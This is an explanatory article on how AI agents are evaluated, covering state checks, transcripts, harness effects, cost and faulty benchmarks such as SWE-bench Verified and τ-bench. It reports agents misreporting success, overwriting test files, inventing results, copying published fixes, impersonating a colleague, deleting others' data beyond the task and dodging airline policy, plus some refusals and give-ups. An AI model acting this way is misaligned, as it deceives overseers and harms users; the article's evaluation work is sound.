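# Grading AI agents on outcome, transcript, tool calls, cost and latency

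## Why is an agent harder to grade than a chatbot's answer?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, inside software that lets it act as well as write. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, refund the money and email the customer. Programmers use agents to repair code, companies use them for customer support, and scientists use them to analyse data. People who build or buy agents usually test how well they work with an evaluation, or "eval", which is a set of test problems with rules for marking the results.

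Grading a single chatbot answer is fairly simple because everything to grade is in one piece of text. The tester sends a prompt, and a grading rule compares the model's response with what the tester expected. If the prompt asks for 17 times 23, the rule passes any response that gives 391.

An agent is harder to grade than a chatbot's answer because its work involves more than one piece of text. The agent reads something, acts, reads the result and acts again, perhaps forty times. By the end, it has changed a database or edited a folder of files, produced a long log, spent money and often kept a customer waiting. A single pass-or-fail mark leaves out most of this information.

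### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary here follows *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A task is one test problem with fixed inputs and stated success criteria. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. A run is one trial of every task in a set, and a rerun is another run with nothing changed.

The outcome of a trial is the state of the environment when the trial ends, such as the rows in a database or the files on a disk. The transcript, also called a trace, trajectory or log, is the full record of the trial, including all messages, model reasoning, tool calls and results. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, the transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

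A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function. To issue a refund, for instance, the model writes the name of the refund function, an order number and an amount. Software outside the model, called the harness or scaffold, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads at its next step. The harness also gives the model its tools, manages how much of the history stays in view, and repeats this process until the model stops or hits a limit. Separate software, called the evaluation harness, sets up the tasks, runs and records the trials, and applies the graders.

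A grader is any procedure that scores some aspect of a trial. A code grader can compare text, run a program's tests, or inspect the environment afterwards for a particular row or file (a state check). Code graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject good answers in an unexpected form. A model grader is a language model that scores the trial against written criteria. It can judge whether an explanation was clear or a tone polite, but it costs more than code and may score the same trial differently each time. Testers calibrate model graders against the judgments of human graders, ideally experts in the subject, but human graders are slow and expensive. A task can have several graders, and any of them can be faulty.

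### Side effects, valid routes and false claims

An agent's wrong step may have already changed something that other people use, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The trial ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under its new name.

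A grader that checks only for a running server gives this trial a zero, the same score it would give an agent that had stopped immediately and asked for help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in web benchmarks, where an agent that leaks a user's credit card details online gets the same score as one that declines to answer.

An agent can also pass a task while doing damage along the way. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 transcripts from software engineering, computer use and science. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, so the trial counted as solved. Their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across the transcripts.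 The tasks required none of them, and three quarters were irreversible. That count is small for so many trials, and it is uncertain because the two model graders behind the audit disagreed more about safety than about anything else. But a grader that checks only for the finished project would miss every such case.

Then there is the matter of routes. Two agents can both do a job properly with different steps in a different order, so a tester cannot simply compare a transcript with a model solution. Anthropic found that checks for an exact sequence of tool calls were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. In one case Claude Opus 4.5 was working on a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written, although Anthropic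 thought its solution better for the customer. (An airline might take another view of the loophole, which is rather the difficulty.)

A tester also can't rely on the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 τ2-bench transcripts from eight model families, including 1,730 failures. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% and 47% of the failures, respectively, ended with the agent claiming success. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. In the telecom tasks, the share was only 3%. Advani suggests that false claims were rarer there because the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, though one domain is weak evidence for that explanation. Labelling errors are unlikely to account for such a wide gap, because Advani sorted the closing messages by pattern-matching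 and the labels agreed with a human reader's in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

### Why early errors matter, and why the usual sum misleads

In a conversation with one question and one answer, a mistake has nowhere to go. In a trial of fifty steps, a wrong belief at step five can shape the other forty-five. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed trials of systems with several agents and found that the fault typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of these failures the transcript contained evidence against the error before the end, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. (A Claude model did the tracing, with human labels as an outside check on most of the trials.)

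A short calculation shows why long tasks are demanding. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, that the steps are independent of one another, and that any single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing 50 steps is then 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

An agent that is almost always right at each step can still fail about two in five long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s as ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy at each step. The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps if p is 99%, and after about 693 if p is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

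Sinha and colleagues offer this as an illustration and state that it assumes step accuracy is constant and independent and the agent never corrects itself. None of these assumptions holds for real agents.

Rahman and colleagues located the first mistake in each transcript and checked whether the agent still solved the task. It did so in 30.5% of cases overall. The rate was 72% in software engineering, where a failing test or an error message tends to expose the mistake whether or not the model's reasoning has caught it, and 19% in computer use, where the environment gives poorer feedback. In the sum above, about 61% of trials contain no mistake and 39% contain at least one. With the same 99% accuracy per step, overall success rises to 89% if agents recover in 72% of the flawed trials, but only to 68% if they recover in 19%. These figures are rough, and the recovery rates leave out failures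 that built up gradually, with no single turning point, which made up about 43% of all failed trials.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents often repair their errors on difficult command-line tasks. Models resolved the problem in 116 of the 133 cases where they diagnosed it or tried a targeted fix. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents which fixed an error partway through a trial were between 1.5 and 4 times more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and an easier task would make both the repair and the success more likely.

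An error can also make later errors more likely. In the software-engineering transcripts of Rahman and colleagues, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that increase probably comes from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to go wrong regardless of the one before. Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of earlier errors. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked for a running total, one word per turn. A capable model can easily do one such turn. They then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the dictionary and instructions had not changed. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

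An agent's accuracy on a given step may vary with the length of the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments with two reasoning models, giving each model the same problem at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt.

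Researchers have not settled whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate, like that of a decaying atom, might explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. He gave up that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton found that success falls faster on short tasks, and more slowly on very long ones, than a constant rate predicts. Zhao then showed that such data cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a failure rate that falls within every task. The 61% is therefore a baseline that shows how small error rates add up, but finding out what a particular agent does after a mistake requires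 examining its individual trials.

### Whose score is it?

A chatbot's answer comes more or less straight from the model, whereas an agent's result comes from a model in a harness, and changing the harness can change the result. Li and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of hard command-line work. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 tasks and GPT solved 31. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38.

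The transcripts suggest some reasons why a model's score changes with the harness. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so the model gets no signal when a command hangs. GPT set its own limits on most of its commands. OpenHands ends a trial after repeated identical failures, which stopped 48 trials in which another model, Kimi K3, kept sending the same malformed request. Like *Finding the Right Fit*, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports different scores for the same model in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

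*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is more sceptical. It tested seven models in three coding harnesses and, unlike most earlier comparisons, reran the same combinations unchanged. No harness was consistently best, and switching harnesses changed the result on about as many tasks as a plain rerun did. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck. Its nineteen-task deficit in PI is much harder to explain that way. The paper also found large effects in particular pairings, with one harness trailing by 8 to 9 points on one model and leading by 14 on another. Because a harness's effect depends on the model, a tester can't subtract a fixed amount from a score to isolate the model's contribution.

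Reruns matter because the same agent behaves differently on each attempt at a task. Models generate text partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different tool call and change the rest of the trial. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent performs.

The cost of running an agent also varies. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software tasks, four times per task, and counted tokens, the word fragments that providers charge for. Agents used on the order of a thousand times as many tokens as models that only chatted or reasoned about code, mainly because an agent's model rereads its growing history at every step. When the same model repeated a task, the most expensive of the four trials typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases trials on one task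 differed thirtyfold in tokens. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy, which levelled off beyond trials of middling cost. The harness also affects cost. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, and it scored higher in PI. More steps also take longer, so the customer's wait can vary too.

### Five things to score

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, recommends that testers report cost, latency and the completeness of the record beside the success rate. With tool calls counted separately, that gives five dimensions:

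- The outcome is what the trial leaves behind in the environment. Is the refund in the database?
- The transcript is the record of how the agent got there. Did it follow the shop's rules and tell the customer the truth?
- The tool calls are the requests through which the agent acted. Did it use the right functions, with the right values, and how many calls failed?
- The cost is what the trial consumed in money. How much does the shop pay for each refund that goes through?
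- The latency is the time the user waits. How long was it before the first reply, and before the whole job was finished?

Tool calls are part of the transcript, but there are practical reasons to score them separately. A tool call has a fixed form, so code can check the function's name and the amount exactly, whereas a model or a person has to judge much of the surrounding text. The agent also acts on the world through tool calls, so any side effect can be traced to one of them. And an agent can reach a good outcome despite making many bad calls. On two of the three benchmarks where Kapoor and colleagues looked for failed tool calls, agents almost never finished a trial without at least one, even when they solved the task.

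### A refund, tried five times

This invented example is loosely modelled on a support task in Anthropic's guide. A customer writes to a shop's support desk asking for an $80 refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, then issue the refund and send a confirmation. The evaluation harness runs five trials with the same agent, each starting from a fresh copy of the shop's database. In the table, the number of tool calls includes failed calls, and the number that failed is in brackets.

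| Trial | Refund recorded | Identity verified | Tool calls (failed) | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 6 (0) | $0.08 | 40 s |
| 2 | Yes | No | 4 (0) | $0.05 | 25 s |
| 3 | No, though the agent says it is done | Yes | 9 (3) | $0.14 | 95 s |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 7 (1) | $0.10 | 50 s |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 6 (0) | $0.08 | 45 s |

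## How do you tell whether the task was done?

The only lasting change the shop's agent should make is an $80 refund in the database, so a tester can grade the outcome with a state check. After each trial, a short program looks up the customer's order in the database. The trial passes if the refunds table holds exactly one refund for that order, for $80, with the status "processed", regardless of what the agent wrote to the customer.

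Trials 1, 2, 4 and 5 pass. Trial 3 fails because the refunds table has no matching row, even though the agent said the refund was done. The pass rate, the share of trials that succeed, is therefore 4 out of 5, or 80%. Trial 2 passes even though the agent never verified the customer's identity, because this check uses the refunds table, which looks the same with or without that step.

### Comparing whole databases

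*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), since succeeded by τ²-bench, is a benchmark built around a larger version of this check. The agent plays a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline. It has tools that read and change a database, and a written policy with rules such as when a customer may exchange an order. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

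When the conversation ends, code compares the final database with the single state that the task's designers expected. For this task, that is the original database plus the return of the water bottle. The code also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts the customer asked about, 54.04 and 41.64. The score multiplies the two results:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the database matches and 0 if it doesn't, and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information and 0 if they don't. The task counts as done only if both are 1. The agent can look things up in any order and word its replies as it likes, because neither changes the database.

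This only works if each task has one correct ending. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote the customer's instructions to settle any choice that could affect the database, such as the payment method. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones with low success rates for ambiguity. They also concede that an agent can get full marks without fully succeeding. An agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy but still passes, as trial 2 does, because the final database is correct.

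Comparing the whole database catches changes that nobody asked for. If the shop's agent had also refunded a second order, a check on the first order alone would miss it. AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, tests for unintended changes as well as completion, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that state checks cover things that should stay the same and accept every end state a correct solution could produce. These two recommendations conflict somewhat, because the more of the database a tester compares, the more harmless variation the check has to allow for.

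### Code, websites, answers and reports

Correct code can take many forms, so testers usually run it instead of comparing it with a model answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this works in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that developers of open-source Python projects have already fixed. The agent gets the description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. After the trial, the evaluation harness applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

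- Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed.
- Tests that pass on the old code and should still pass, to show that the agent has not broken something else.

The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

For agents that use websites, the page on the screen is only part of the outcome. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks the address and contents of the final page. If the task changes data, it also checks the system behind the page, since a site can show an order confirmation without having stored the order. OSWorld gives the agent a whole computer to operate. Anthropic explains that OSWorld's scripts then inspect files, application settings, databases and parts of the screen such as buttons and menus.

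Some tasks end in a short answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. Code can compare the answer with the known one, but even this comparison is easy to get wrong. If the grader requires an exact match, it may reject "$4.2 million" because the answer key has "4,200,000". If it only searches the response for the right answer, it may accept a response that says this answer is wrong, or one that lists every possible answer. Stating the required format in the task avoids many of these problems.

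A long research report has no single correct text, so testers score it against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Anthropic suggests checking whether the sources the agent retrieved support its claims (groundedness), whether the report includes the key facts (coverage), and whether the agent relied on authoritative sources or just took the first ones it found (source quality). It makes sense to score these separately, because a report's sources can support every claim and still be unreliable. Even experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and the facts can change after the tester writes the rubric. A model usually grades the report, so the tester has to calibrate the model first.

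### Partial credit

A pass-or-fail mark can be too coarse for a task with several parts. Anthropic's example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. That agent is better than one that fails immediately, and a tester can reflect the difference by giving partial credit for each completed part. A tester can also make some parts required and award points for the rest.

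Partial credit is most useful when an agent still fails most of its tasks. If two versions of an agent each complete none of 50 tasks, their pass rates are identical, but partial credit can show the developer whether one gets much further than the other. It is less useful for deciding whether an agent is ready for customers, because a partly completed refund doesn't help them.

The points can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose the tester gives one point each for verifying the customer, recording the refund and sending the confirmation. If the agent in trial 3 sent a confirmation, it gets two points, one of them for telling the customer something false. An agent that hit the same error and admitted it would get only one. The tester can fix this by counting the confirmation only when the refund exists. But the agent in trial 2 would still get two points if it sent a confirmation, even though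 it paid out money without checking the customer's identity. A shop may well consider that worse than an incomplete refund, so the tester might make the identity check compulsory.

### When graders reject good work

Outcome graders sometimes pass failed work or reject correct work, so a low score may be due more to the test than to the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied randomly, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. With these faults fixed and a less constrained harness, the model scored 95%.

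Grading faults explain only part of that rise. Opus 4.5 scored 77.78% with Anthropic's own harness, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. That suggests the new harness added about 36 points and the corrected grading about 17, although fixing the grading first might have given a different split. The older Opus 4.1 scored only 42.22% in the same harness, so the harness did not make the tasks easy for every model. The leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now describes the benchmark as solved.

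Other faults come from a mismatch between the instructions and the grader. An audit of Terminal-Bench showed that an agent could fail a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, because the tests checked only one location. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had tasks that told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated target did better. Such a fault can rank a less obedient model above a more obedient one, as well as lower scores overall.

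A grader can also stop working after its release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks in the Chrome browser had broken because the websites had changed. As a result, one agent's score on the Chrome tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

The flight-booking case from τ²-bench is harder to judge. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader counted refusal as the correct response. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, a technical report released with the model, describes two ways the model got around the rule. Sometimes it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". At other times, it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. The system card acknowledges that both workarounds conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy. When Anthropic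 reworded the policy to rule out every way of making a change, the model stopped using them.

So the model correctly read what the policy literally allowed, but the grader's expected outcome was probably what the airline wanted. The original τ-bench paper adds to the confusion by illustrating its airline tasks with an agent that correctly refuses to change a basic economy flight and offers to cancel and rebook instead.

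Anthropic also tested its models on a version of the airline tasks that corrected the loopholes and several other faults. Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1% and 70% on the original tasks, and 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected ones. The gap of about ten points was not visible in the original scores, and Anthropic recommends against using the original airline section to compare models.

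### When graders accept bad work

An agent can sometimes pass by doing nothing. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks involve requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38% on the airline section, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 35%.

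Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that an agent can pass a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. They also define outcome validity, which requires that a passing mark shows the agent did the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity.

Weak tests are a common cause of poor outcome validity. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, and checks the programs on random numbers. The numbers always had the same shapes and memory layouts, so programs that would fail on other arrangements passed, and the benchmark overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, counted a "sleep" command in a database log as evidence of one kind of attack. An agent could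 put the word in its request without the database executing it, which inflated scores by 32.5%. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, agents could score 100% without solving any tasks by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes.

Testers can easily find some of these faults by running an agent that does nothing before they test a real one. If that agent passes a task, the task needs another check. A refusal task, for example, could also require the agent to tell the customer which rule applies.

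### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove the faulty tasks from SWE-bench. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

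One reason was that the tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem in a project called pylint imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. An agent could fix the problem and still fail because it had given its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and covered work that the description left out. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

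At least 59.4% of the 138 problems in the audit were flawed, but OpenAI had chosen those problems because a model struggled with them. The Decoder wrongly applied that rate to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research institute Epoch AI had previously estimated. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

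OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the test material during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Contamination also makes unfair tests harder to spot, because a model that remembers the answer can pass them. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

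The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. That is possible, but anyone can check the faults in the pylint and sympy tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, though it still reports results on 484 of the tasks.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Even a perfect set of tests only shows that code works. The people who maintain a software project also care whether the code is readable, fits the existing design and leaves unrelated files alone. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that grades agents on whether a maintainer would merge their changes, meaning accept them into the project. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over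 40 hours on each task.

FrontierCode combines several kinds of grader:

- Ordinary tests check that the new code works, and commands check that the project still builds and meets its formatting rules.
- The evaluation harness runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there would not have caught the bug.
- Scope checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much.
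- For complex tasks, a language model adapts the reference tests to the names and structure the agent chose. This addresses the kind of problem that the pylint task had.
- A model grader reviews the quality of the code against written instructions.

In FrontierCode, the maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would reject a change that failed any of them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, so only work that is good enough to merge can get partial credit.

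One FrontierCode blocker failed a solution whose output was exactly right. The task asked for a new function to handle all warning messages. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. If someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the message would be split up. Many maintainers would agree with failing the solution, but probably not all, so a FrontierCode score partly measures how well an agent matches the judgment of particular people.

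Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code that the prompt doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 at 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon at 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These are average scores rather than pass rates, and a mergeable solution can lose points for style, so the share of solutions that pass every blocker is at least as high as the score.

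Changes merged into real projects are imperfect reference solutions. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because reviewers found overlooked edge cases. In one project, an automated audit found a security hole in the accepted code.

Outsiders can't easily check the benchmark, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI labels the previous version "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI now recommends, but that is Cognition's assessment of its own work. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

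The low scores do fit other evidence that current models fall short of professional standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

### Checking the tasks and graders

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a known answer that passes all the graders. This proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct answer, but not that they will accept other correct answers. For example, every task in SWE-bench came with a working fix by the project's own developers, and the one for pylint passed its tests.

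FrontierCode's task writers therefore write a second valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the grading is too rigid. They also try to pass with a solution they know is wrong, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, to check whether the grading is too lenient.

With a good task, two experts would also independently agree on whether a trial passed. If they disagree, the instructions or the criteria need work. Agreement doesn't guarantee a sound task, though, since SWE-bench Verified had three reviewers for each problem and still contained dozens of faulty ones.

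Results can point to broken tasks. Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. OpenAI's audit gives this some support. More than half of the problems it covered were faulty, though OpenAI chose problems that o3 could not solve reliably, a looser condition than failing every time. About 40% had no serious fault, so a tester should investigate such a task before deleting it. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd patterns, such as an agent failing only the easy tasks, some of which may be impossible, or succeeding only on the hard ones, where it may have found a shortcut.

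Finally, each trial needs a clean environment. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left over from earlier trials. Public code has a similar problem, because a project's later history contains the human fix. Epoch AI removes that history from its SWE-bench tasks and cuts off network access. For the newer benchmark, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the original history until grading and blocking access to GitHub, which hosts the code.

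The tester also needs to restore the shop's database between trials of the refund task. Otherwise, the refund from trial 1 would still be there at the end of trial 3. A check for any matching refund would then wrongly pass trial 3, while a check for exactly one would fail every trial once a second refund had gone through.

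## What does the transcript show that the outcome hides?

Trial 2 of the refund task passed the state check even though the agent never verified the customer's identity. The transcript shows that the agent looked up the order and read the shop's refund policy, which requires verification, before it paid out the $80 and sent a confirmation.

Reading transcripts can change how we interpret a result. Some agents pass by copying answers, some fail because a test is broken, and some do damage that the score leaves out. Researchers have searched large collections of transcripts for all three problems, usually using a language model to do most of the reading.

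### Passes that should not count

Kapoor and colleagues, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), searched 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model (here GPT-5) looks for behaviour that the researchers describe. One of the benchmarks, AssistantBench, sets web research tasks. In eight cases, the agent came across the benchmark's own answers online, for example in the copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried on without the answer in one of these trials, and GPT-4.1 decided against using it in another, so fewer than eight passes are in doubt for this reason.

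On CORE-Bench, some agents skipped the work of reproducing a paper's results. When a simulation would not finish, one agent guessed from general knowledge which of two scheduling programs had used more energy. Another edited a script to insert made-up numbers. A grader that only compares answers would pass a guess that happened to be correct.

Copying was far more common in Liu and Han's coding trials. In their early runs, agents had web access while they worked on problems whose fixes were already public. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and did the rest without network access.

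The models could have solved many of the problems anyway, so the 71% is not the share of undeserved passes. Liu and Han tried DeepSeek and Qwen models without web access on the easier tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the models still passed 67% to 84% of them. But nobody could have told from the early scores how well the models did unaided.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in practice, as well as record whether it succeeded once. Looking up a known fix is arguably what a sensible programmer would do, but an agent that relies on published fixes will do worse on a company's private code, where there are none. The US standards agency NIST similarly uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the designers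 did not intend it to have, and that it would lack in the realistic setting the test imitates.

Other shortcuts break an explicit rule. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks the rules. AISI used a model grader to search transcripts for such behaviour, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the grader may miss cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in AISI's cyber tests took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, so asking the agent is a poor substitute for reading the transcript.

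Models seem to differ widely in how often they cheat. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of trials in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of trials, so the company that made a model doesn't fully explain the gap.

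A tester shouldn't subtract these rates from a pass rate, because Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This is better described as damage to another team's work than as a pass the agent didn't earn. Gray Swan also keeps its scenarios private, so outsiders can't easily check individual verdicts.

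### Failures that are not the agent's fault

On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed trials. For CORE-Bench, Kapoor and colleagues report obstacles in 40% of failures and 11% of successes. On AssistantBench the figures are 56% and 2%, but much of that gap comes from how obstacles were counted. The grader was told to count only trials that ended without a final answer, and such trials could hardly succeed.

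These figures also don't show whether the agents would have succeeded without the obstacles. To find that out, a tester would have to restore each trial to the moment before the obstacle, remove it, and let the agent continue. Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to do this.

Sometimes the benchmark and the harness give the agent conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions were to return nothing if the agent couldn't find the information, while the harness's were to return some text and set a marker to show it had failed. When Claude Opus 4 tried to abstain by following the harness's instructions and explained what was missing, the benchmark graded the explanation as an answer.

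A failure may also reflect a refusal and reveal little about ability. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study of agents based on nine models, which attempted 71 hacking exercises. That produced 6,390 transcripts, or ten per model for each exercise, and many were as long as a novel. AISI wanted to know whether the pass rates reflected what the models could really do, and it found several reasons for doubt:

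- One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%.
- Several agents gave up on difficult exercises at a high rate. About 30% of their messages contained words to the effect that nobody could solve the task with the information provided.
- The instructions required a tool call in every turn, but two agents made one in fewer than half of their turns.

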